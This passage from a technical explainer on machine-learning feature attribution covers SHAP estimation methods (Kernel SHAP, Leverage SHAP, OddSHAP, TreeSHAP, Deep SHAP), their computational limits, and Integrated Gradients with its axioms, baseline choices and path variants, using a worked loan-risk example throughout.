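In the loan model with the no-problems baseline, the missed payment adds either 20 or 50 points depending on the order, so an estimate from a single random order is 15 points away from the true share of 35. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders averaged, so it falls to about 1.5 points with 100 orders and 0.15 with 10,000.

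We can remove the sampling error in this example by following each sampled order with its reverse. The missed payment then joins before the debt in one order and after it in the other, so the average is always exactly 35. Each such pair of orders gives exact SHAP values for any model whose interactions involve at most two features.

### Kernel SHAP

Early sampling methods drew separate samples for each feature. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses every query to estimate all the shares at once. It draws a set of coalitions, queries the model for each, and fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are present. LIME does much the same, but chooses its weights by a rule of thumb. Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of k features the weight

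(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all the coalitions has the Shapley values as its coefficients. They later found that econometricians had published an equivalent result.

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which effectively gives them infinite weight. In practice, the regression has to match the model exactly on both, so the constant φ₀ equals v(∅) and the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).

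For the loan model, M is 3. The weight is 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a coalition of one feature and 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a coalition of two, so all six remaining coalitions count equally:

| Features present | Rise above 10 percent in the model | Rise in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | φₐ |
| b | 10 | φ_b |
| c | 0 | φ_c |
| a, b | 60 | φₐ + φ_b |
| a, c | 20 | φₐ + φ_c |
| b, c | 10 | φ_b + φ_c |

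The regression minimises the sum of the squared differences between the last two columns. Because the three shares must add up to 60, we can replace φₐ + φ_b with 60 − φ_c, and the other two pairs likewise. The sum to minimise becomes

(φₐ − 20)² + (φₐ − 50)² + (φ_b − 10)² + (φ_b − 40)² + 2φ_c²

The number with the smallest total squared distance from 20 and 50 is their average, 35. In the same way, φ_b is 25 and φ_c is 0. The three values add up to 60, as required. The 20 and 50 are the missed payment's contributions without and with the debt, so the regression gives the same average as the table of six orders.

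The weights differ more as the number of features grows. With thirty features, a coalition of one has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of fifteen. Kernel SHAP cannot query every coalition when there are many features, so it samples them with probabilities proportional to these weights. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP reached the same accuracy with fewer queries than sampling each feature separately, while LIME's results could differ significantly from the Shapley values.

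### More accuracy from the same number of queries

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, derived better ones from leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data matters to a regression's fit. Each row in Kernel SHAP's regression is a coalition, and they proved that all coalitions of a given size have the same score and that every size has the same total score. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With thirty features, about 26 percent of Kernel SHAP's draws contain either one feature or all but one, compared with 7 percent for Leverage SHAP.

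Musco and Witter compared the methods on boosted-tree models, for which they could calculate exact SHAP values. The table gives each method's typical error with ten queries per feature, as a percentage of the overall magnitude of the SHAP values.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Health survey | 23% | 8% | 7% |
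| Community crime rates | 34% | 15% | 12% |

The library's version does much better than the basic one because it queries each coalition only once when it can cover all coalitions of a given size, and because it pairs each coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP has about half the squared error of the library's version, so its typical error is only about 30 percent lower.

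They also proved that the regression can be nearly optimal with a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The error in the resulting shares depends on how well a sum of single-feature effects can fit the model, so a model with strong feature interactions needs more queries. A separate team later proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.

Pairing coalitions had worked well for years before anyone fully explained why. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a general explanation. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two:

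odd part of v(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If a feature raises the even part by 5 when it joins in one order, it lowers the even part by 5 in the reverse order, because it then joins the complements of the same coalitions, and the two changes cancel. Pairing separates the two parts in the regression, so errors in fitting the even part don't affect the Shapley values.

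Their own method, OddSHAP, adds interactions to the regression but only in the odd part. It queries pairs of coalitions and fits boosted trees to the results, uses those trees to find the strongest odd terms, and then fits a regression with these terms included. The next table shows each method's mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's, at about 100 queries per feature:

| Method | Text model, 14 features | Cancer data, 30 | Health survey, 79 | Crime data, 101 |
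|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 13 | 26 | 60 | 21 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1.7 | 7.6 | 11 | 5.8 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.7 | 71 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| FFD-RD | 35 | 0.15 | not run | not run |
| OddSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the queries and then corrects for the trees' errors. FFD-RD queries a fixed design of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. That assumption suits many tree models but fails badly on the text model. The number of queries FFD-RD needs also grows with the square of the number of features. OddSHAP was the most consistent method overall, but it has an advantage only with more than about ten queries per feature. Below that, it returns the estimate from its boosted trees. Its calculations also slow down sharply as the number of queries grows.

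Even an efficient estimator can require many model evaluations. For the crime data, explaining one prediction took 11,126 queries, each averaging the model's output over 50 background cases, or about 556,000 model outputs in total.

### TreeSHAP

Tree models allow an exact calculation of SHAP values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates the values for each tree separately and adds them up, as additivity permits. When a tree tests a feature that is present, TreeSHAP follows the branch that fits the case. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training cases that took it.

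Suppose we write the loan model as a tree that tests for a missed payment and then for high debt, and we count the bank's past borrowers along each branch. Half of them had missed a payment, and 40 percent of those had high debt. For the applicant with both problems, the leaf that predicts 70 percent gets a weight of 1 if both features are present, 0.4 if only the missed payment is present, 0.5 if only the debt is present, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if neither is present.

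TreeSHAP doesn't list these coalitions one by one. A coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm keeps one running total per size as it moves down the tree. After the missed payment, the totals are 0.5 for no features and 1 for one feature. At the test for debt, leaving the debt out multiplies a total by 0.4, and including it multiplies the total by 1 and moves it up one size:

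- no features: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- one feature: 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9
- two features: 1 × 1 = 1

At the leaf, TreeSHAP removes one feature at a time from the totals to calculate that feature's share. A branch that tests ten different features needs 11 totals instead of 1,024 coalitions.

For T trees with up to L leaves each, a maximum depth of D, and M features, Tree SHAP reduces the running time from the order of TL2^M to the order of TLD², so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

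However, this version, called path-dependent, only approximates the conditional expectation. It accounts for earlier tests on a branch but not later ones, so its shares can depend on how the tree arranges its tests. The table compares them with the marginal (interventional) and conditional shares from the previous section. The value is always 28 with no features present and 70 with both.

| Calculation | v with a only | v with b only | Share of missed payment (a) | Share of high debt (b) |
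|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests a first | 46 | 45 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests b first | 38 | 70 | 5 | 37 |
| Interventional, either tree | 38 | 45 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Exact conditional expectation | 46 | 70 | 9 | 33 |

The two trees make identical predictions, yet the missed payment gets 21.5 points from one and 5 from the other. An ensemble of many trees mixes different arrangements, which may reduce the effect but won't necessarily eliminate it.

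In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) added an interventional version that computes the marginal shares. It compares the case with one background case at a time, following both branches only where the two cases would take different ones. It then averages over the R background cases, so its running time is O(TRL). The result depends on the trees' predictions, not on how their tests are arranged. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases but kept the path-dependent version as the default.

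Neither version works on a neural network such as TabPFN-3.5, which leads the September 2026 accuracy table. An analyst can still explain its predictions with the sampling estimators, but they take much more computation per prediction.

### Limits on exact calculation

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) showed that no one is likely to find a similar shortcut for every model, or to repair path-dependent TreeSHAP so that it gives exact conditional shares. The paper proves that some of the problems it studies are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Every known method for such problems can take exponential time, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast one exists.

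When features are independent, computing the SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. Conversely, one can recover the SHAP values by calculating the average several times with altered feature probabilities and solving a set of linear equations.

| How the features are distributed | Model | Exact SHAP values |
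|---|---|---|
| Independent | Linear regression, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees | polynomial time |
| Independent | Logistic regression that outputs a probability, neural networks with S-shaped units | #P-hard |
| Related through one common cause (naive Bayes) | Even a model that returns one of its features | NP-hard |
| As in the training data, with conditional expectations | Even a model that returns one of its features | #P-hard |

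In the last two rows, the model is very simple, so the difficulty comes entirely from the correlations between features. These are worst-case results, so a particular dataset may still be manageable. They don't apply to interventional TreeSHAP because it doesn't use conditional expectations.

In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) studied yes/no models built from AND, OR and NOT gates. They found a polynomial-time method for computing SHAP values in circuits where the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature and the inputs to an OR gate are never true together. For circuits with only one of these properties, computing SHAP values is #P-hard.

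An extended version of that work, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), shows that approximation has limits too. It considers rules such as "approve if the applicant has a guarantor, or has no debt and a steady job". For long rules of this form, under standard assumptions, no efficient randomized method can guarantee every share to within a chosen percentage, and even deciding which of two features has the larger share is hard. This is consistent with the guarantee for Leverage SHAP, which limits the error of the list of shares as a whole. A small share can still be off by a large percentage, and two close shares can come out in the wrong order.

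### Deep SHAP

For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed a fast approximation called Deep SHAP. It breaks the network into simple parts, such as weighted sums, single activation functions and units that pick the largest of their inputs. Each part's exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. Deep SHAP turns these values into multipliers and chains them from the output back to the features, as DeepLIFT does.

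The chaining is exact for a linear network but not in general. For the second of the two equivalent networks described earlier, Deep SHAP gives 2 and −1, the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. This error, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink with more computing time. An analyst can check the attributions for a few predictions by running a sampling estimator on the same network with the same background data.

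### What to check before trusting the numbers

The simplest way to test whether a sampling method has used enough queries is to repeat the calculation with a different random seed. If the order of the top features changes, the method needs more queries. Kernel SHAP's regression forces the values to add up to the right total however few coalitions are sampled, so a correct total doesn't show that the estimates are reliable.

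The background data needs the same care, because it determines which comparison the shares describe and a small sample adds noise of its own. The bank's past borrowers have an average predicted risk of 28 percent, but an average over ten randomly chosen borrowers would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and over 200 borrowers by about 1.6. Repeating the calculation on the same ten borrowers would not reveal this error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting such choices alongside any ranking of features. For a tree model, the report should also say whether the shares are path-dependent or interventional.

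Finally, a reader has to know which output the shares add up to. Many classifiers first compute log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. The trees in a boosted-tree classifier usually add up to the log-odds, so TreeSHAP's shares are in log-odds unless the analyst asks for something else. The same share can therefore change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but one of 1 percent only to 2.7 percent.

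SHAP values for log-odds can't be converted to probabilities one at a time, because the conversion is nonlinear and the results would no longer add up. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for such a change of output, so the analyst has to calculate them again for the probability, which can be much harder. For a logistic regression with independent features, the log-odds are a linear formula and their SHAP values can be worked out by hand, but computing exact SHAP values for the probability is #P-hard.

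## How Integrated Gradients works, and how its baseline is chosen

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a neural network's prediction without sampling coalitions. It moves every feature from a baseline to its real value at the same rate and adds up the network's gradients along the way. For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image. Each gradient calculation gives the slopes for all the pixels at once, so one explanation usually takes no more than a few hundred calculations. But IG needs a model with useful gradients, so it doesn't work on boosted trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

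### Reading the formula

Sundararajan and colleagues define the share of feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α measures progress along the straight line between them. The point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline when α is 0 and the input when α is 1. With a black baseline, the points along the line are copies of the photograph that get steadily brighter as α increases.

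The expression in square brackets is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at one of these points. The integral averages that slope over the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from one end of the line to the other. A feature's share is therefore its change multiplied by its average slope. Gradient times input, by contrast, uses only the slope at the end of the line.

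Averaging the slope along the path solves the saturation problem. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the plain gradient is 0 at x = 2, so x gets no importance. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 until x reaches 1, which is halfway, and 0 after that, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives a share of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

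For the loan model, let the missed payment (a) and the high debt (b) take any value between 0 and 1. On the line from an applicant with no problems to one with both, a and b both equal α. The slope for a is 20 + 30α, which averages 35, and the slope for b is 10 + 30α, which averages 25. These shares equal the Shapley values from the same baseline.

### Why the shares add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which states that adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change. Write the output along the path as a function of α alone:

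g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′))

As α increases, each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the features' effects:

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG shares on the right. The shares therefore add up to the prediction f(x) minus the baseline prediction f(x′).

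This proof relies on slopes, but a ReLU network has corners where slopes don't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it was enough for the output to be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this condition is too weak. For example, Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 even though its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so its slopes add up to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, which excludes the staircase, and if slopes exist at almost every point on the path itself.

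The second condition can fail for an ordinary function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on the path, and the function has no gradient where they are equal, so IG is undefined. An exact tie along a whole path should be rare in real data.

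IG also satisfies the two properties that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticise earlier methods. The first, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero share. In IG, every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets nothing, so by completeness the feature that changed gets the whole difference in output.

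The second property is implementation invariance, which IG inherits from plain gradients. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both of the equivalent networks that DeepLIFT treated differently.

### Cost sharing and other paths

IG comes from economics. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a project's cost among people who want different amounts from it. The method increases everyone's demand together from zero, in fixed proportions, and averages the cost of one more unit of each person's demand along the way. Each person pays that average multiplied by her full demand. IG is the same method with a model's output in place of the cost and a baseline in place of zero demand.

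Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, but a path method can use any path between them on which no feature reverses direction. Lerma and Lucas use the product x₁x₂ as an example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If we draw the path inside a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, x₁'s share is the area under the path and x₂'s share is the area above it. The shares always add up to 1. If x₁ moves all the way to 1 before x₂ changes, there is no area under the path, so x₁'s share is 0. The straight line gives each feature half.

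Each order of adding features is a path along the edges of the square. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all of these paths, while IG uses the diagonal path.

### The uniqueness dispute

To justify the straight-line path, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry means that two interchangeable features get equal attributions if they have the same baseline value and the same input value. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all these conditions. Researchers later found counterexamples to both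 claims.

The first claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing by Eric Friedman. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman considered only costs that never fall as demand grows and shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so an attribution method must allow negative shares. Without Friedman's restrictions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

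For the product x₁x₂, for example, we could go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then take the diagonal to (1, 1). The loop gives x₁ a share of −1 and x₂ a share of 1, and the diagonal adds 1/2 to each. The final shares, −1/2 and 3/2, add up to 1, but x₁ gets a negative share even though raising it never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from the baseline toward the input. They proved that the methods that still qualify are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

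Lerma and Lucas found the counterexample to the second claim. The symmetry condition applies only when two features have matching values, so a method can satisfy it by using the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They admit that such a rule is artificial and see no reason to use it, but it shows that symmetry alone doesn't require a straight path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that IG is the only method that satisfies certain stronger sets of axioms:

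| Starting conditions | Further conditions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| A single path on which no feature reverses direction | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| Completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom | Symmetric monotonicity |
| A fixed rule for dividing products of powers | Continuity of Taylor approximations |

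Affine scale invariance means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its share. This forces every path to have the same shape, so a method can't switch between lines and curves. Proportionality means that if the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's share must be proportional to its value.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never larger than another's, even in a different model, its share per unit of change is not larger either. For networks with ReLUs, the result based on this axiom also needs non-decreasing positivity or an adjusted version of the monotonicity axiom. The last result covers only smooth functions and requires the shares for polynomial approximations of a model to approach the shares for the model itself.

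These theorems strengthen the case that IG is unique, but they matter only to someone who wants the extra axioms. Proportionality makes sense for investors in the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems less natural for a predictive model. They also doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose.

### Where IG and Shapley values disagree

The table compares IG with Shapley values for three functions, with a baseline of (0, 0) each time:

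| Function | Input | IG shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x₁²x₂ | (1, 1) | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

In the first row, x₁ is the smaller feature along the whole line, so the output depends only on x₁. For the Shapley value, whichever feature changes first has no effect on the output, because the other is still 0, and whichever changes second adds 1.

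IG can be unstable for this function. It gives all the credit to x₁ at the input (1, 1.01), but to x₂ at (1.01, 1). Shapley values give each feature very close to half the credit at both inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which IG can be hypersensitive to small changes in the input.

In the second row, the slopes are 2x₁x₂ for the first feature and x₁² for the second. On the line, both features equal α, so the slopes are 2α² and α², which average 2/3 and 1/3. IG always divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ it would give x₁ a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split naive in that case. An equal split is still reasonable for someone who wants to know which features the output needed, since setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

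In the third row, the features are in the ratio 5 to 1, and so are their IG shares. Sundararajan and Najmi find this proportionality a bit more principled than the Shapley result.

The two methods are closely related despite these differences. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature into m equal steps, treat each step as a separate player and compute the steps' Shapley values. For x₁²x₂, the values of x₁'s steps add up to 0.5 when m is 1, 0.583 when m is 2 and 0.65 when m is 10. As m grows, the paths formed by adding steps in random order get closer to the diagonal, and x₁'s total approaches its IG share of 2/3.

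IG therefore depends on what the model does with partly changed features. That is reasonable for pixels, which can be half as bright, but a payment is either missed or not. Since a is always 0 or 1 for a real applicant, a² equals a, and the bank could write the interaction in its formula as 30a²b instead of 30ab without changing anyone's predicted risk. The IG shares would change from 35 and 25 to 40 and 20, while the Shapley values would stay the same. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two formulas give different outputs when a is between 0 and 1.

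For photographs, the inputs along IG's path may be more realistic than those used to compute the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi note that IG with a black baseline produces versions of the photograph at different intensities. Computing the Shapley value requires images that mix black pixels with real ones, and these may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Computing the integral

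Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output was highly nonlinear along the path. By comparison, a Shapley estimate for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network for each feature order.

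"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" advises developers to check whether the shares add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline, and to use more steps if they don't. In the loan model, 20 steps give 35.75 for the missed payment and 25.75 for the debt, a total of 61.5 instead of 60. With 300 steps, the total is 60.1. The totals are too high because the calculation uses the slope at the end of each step, and the slopes are rising. Using the slope at the middle of each step would give the exact answer here.

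This check is more informative for Integrated Gradients than for Kernel SHAP, whose regression forces the total to be right. It can still miss errors that cancel out, so an analyst might also double the number of steps and see whether the largest attributions change. Google Cloud's documentation page *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions can change dramatically with more steps.

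DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, by contrast, goes from the baseline to the input in one step. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the rule's results approach those of IG when the input moves in smaller and smaller steps.

### Early uses on real networks

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. With a black baseline, the attributions in their published example fell on a few small spots that matched visible lesions. The attributions were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, which suggested to the researchers that the network focused on the boundaries. One example cannot show how often the attributions match the lesions, and a match would not prove that the network's grades are right.

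For a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer required, the attributions picked out sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, and suggested a new one, "total number". They also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, a false pattern that a developer would want to remove.

In the chemistry application, the networks predict whether a molecule will be active against a target, such as a protein or an enzyme. Their inputs describe each atom and each pair of atoms, and the baseline sets all these inputs to zero. For one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46 percent of the score and all other pairs contributed −3 percent.

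In a second chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The researchers inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heat map because the attributions raised a specific suspicion that the researchers could confirm in the network's design.

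### What a black baseline hides

IG multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any feature that equals its baseline value gets a share of zero. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if a network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers. The shares still add up to the right total, but only pixels that aren't black contribute to it.

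A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. Google Cloud suggests using a black and a white baseline together, and a TensorFlow tutorial averages the two results. A black pixel then gets half of its share from the white baseline. But averaging may only move the blind spot. In a linear model where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average share is

wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5)

where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. A mid-grey pixel therefore gets nothing, however large its weight.

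Sundararajan and colleagues give two tests for a good baseline. Its score should be near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly all of the prediction, and it should contain no signal of its own. The second test is needed because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. For text, they recommend a vector of zeros, because language networks represent each word as a list of numbers and training tends to keep those numbers small for unimportant words.

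A black image can fail the first test. When Cui and Fan (2026) gave one to an object-detection network in their preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, the network still produced boxes and class scores. If a black image scores 0.3 for some class and a photograph scores 0.9, the IG shares account for only the difference of 0.6. Cui and Fan would keep the black image but report its output as the reference point, which at least makes the comparison clear.

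### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

A blurred copy of the photograph, used as the baseline, keeps the broad areas of colour but removes the detail, so pixels get credit for differing from their surroundings. Parts of a black bird can now get credit, but the middle of a large, evenly black wing hardly changes when blurred, so it still gets almost none.

A baseline of random noise differs from the photograph at nearly every pixel, so no colour automatically gets an attribution of zero. However, the attributions change with each draw of the noise. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends averaging over many baselines, because a constant image usually biases the result.

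*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced a version of this called expected gradients, which draws the baselines from the data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over randomly chosen baselines x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. The method draws both at once, so it needs only one gradient per sample instead of a full path for every baseline. The shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the data. The same paper uses expected gradients during training to penalise a network whose attributions conflict with what its developers want.

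For the loan applicant with both problems, expected gradients over the bank's past borrowers give the same shares as her marginal Shapley values, 17.5 points for the missed payment and 24.5 for the debt. The two methods agree here because her IG and Shapley shares are equal whichever past borrower is used as the baseline.

Using training photographs as baselines avoids the artificial look of a plain black image. But the points between two photographs look like double exposures, which the network probably hasn't seen either. The method also still has a blind spot in a linear model, where a pixel of average brightness gets a share of zero. And with an average over many baselines, we can no longer answer a specific question, such as why the network chose this photograph's label over the one it would give a black image.

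### Noise along the path

IG maps of photographs often look speckled, with scattered pixels getting large shares of the attribution for no obvious reason. Researchers generally blame sharp fluctuations in the gradient, which IG includes in its sum.

SmoothGrad, a 2017 technique, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting gradients or IG maps. Averaging partly cancels out the fluctuations in either case. Averaging 50 IG maps takes 50 times as long as computing one, and the result describes noisy versions of the photograph as well as the photograph itself.

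Other methods change the path. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the features with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. Its path depends on the model, so the attributions for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of their attributions.

Applied strictly to the loan model, this rule also changes how the interaction is divided. At the start, the slope is 10 for the debt and 20 for the missed payment, so the debt moves first. Its slope stays at 10 until it has moved all the way, and the missed payment then moves with a slope of 50. The shares become 10 for the debt and 50 for the missed payment. The whole interaction now goes to the missed payment, even though this model has no noise to avoid.

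Other methods try to keep the path close to realistic images by using a generative model, a network trained to produce such images. *FRInGe* (2026) tested one version whose path ends at the generative model's reconstruction of the photograph, so that version's attributions describe a prediction for a slightly different picture.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but averages IG over baselines drawn from points along it. The paper proves that with uniform sampling this is the same as multiplying the slope at each point by α, which requires no extra computation. Slopes near the original baseline therefore count for little, and those near the input count almost fully. If the noise is independent at every point, the variance of each share falls to one third of its usual value.

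They confirmed this figure on three small formulas, each with three variables, by adding artificial noise to the gradients in 1,000 trials, but they did not test a trained network. The reduction is also less useful than it sounds, because the shares shrink too. For a linear model, every share is halved, while cutting the variance to one third lowers the typical error by only 42 percent, so the noise is larger relative to the shares than before. The loan applicant's shares drop from 35 and 25 to 20 and 15. They now add up to the 35 points between her risk and the average prediction along the path, instead of the 60 points between her risk and the baseline.

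### Spectral paths and how to compare variants

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to build the path from the baseline to the photograph. The decomposition writes the difference between the two images as a sum of simple patterns, and the path adds these from strongest to weakest. Strong patterns tend to capture large shapes, and weak ones fine texture and noise, so the network's input shows a recognisable object before most of the fine detail is added.

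The methods were compared by adding pixels to an image in order of attributed importance and tracking the network's confidence in its answer, then doing the same while removing pixels. The score is the average confidence while adding pixels minus the average confidence while removing them, so a higher score is better. ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3 are image classifiers, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

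| Method | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, InceptionV3 | Flowers, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.318 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.312 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.322 |

On ImageNet, Spectral IG roughly doubles the score of ordinary IG for two of the networks. With VGG16 on the flower photographs, it is barely better than IG, and Guided IG is worse. With ResNet18, Blur IG beats Spectral IG on photographs of pets and flowers, so no path is best in every case. Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, about 16 percent longer than ordinary IG.

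Removing pixels creates strange images, so Kim and colleagues also retrained a network after deleting the pixels each method ranked highest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, deleting the half of the pixels that Spectral IG ranked highest cut accuracy to about 30 percent, lower than for any other method they compared. They note that their path is mathematically optimal only for rebuilding the image from a limited number of patterns, which doesn't guarantee that the attributions match what the network computes.

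The comparison also mixes the effects of the path and the baseline, because Blur IG starts from a blurred image while the other path methods in the table start from a black one. Some of Blur IG's lead over ordinary IG may therefore come from its baseline rather than its path.

The advantage of a spectral path may also be limited to images. In a small test on text, it came close to ordinary IG only when Kim and colleagues set it to introduce nearly all the patterns together, which makes the path almost straight. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the weight of each gradient rather than the path, so it can work with any model that has gradients. But as with path sampling, it is unclear whether any such weighting removes noise or part of the effect that the shares should measure.

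## Feature interactions and explanations of language models

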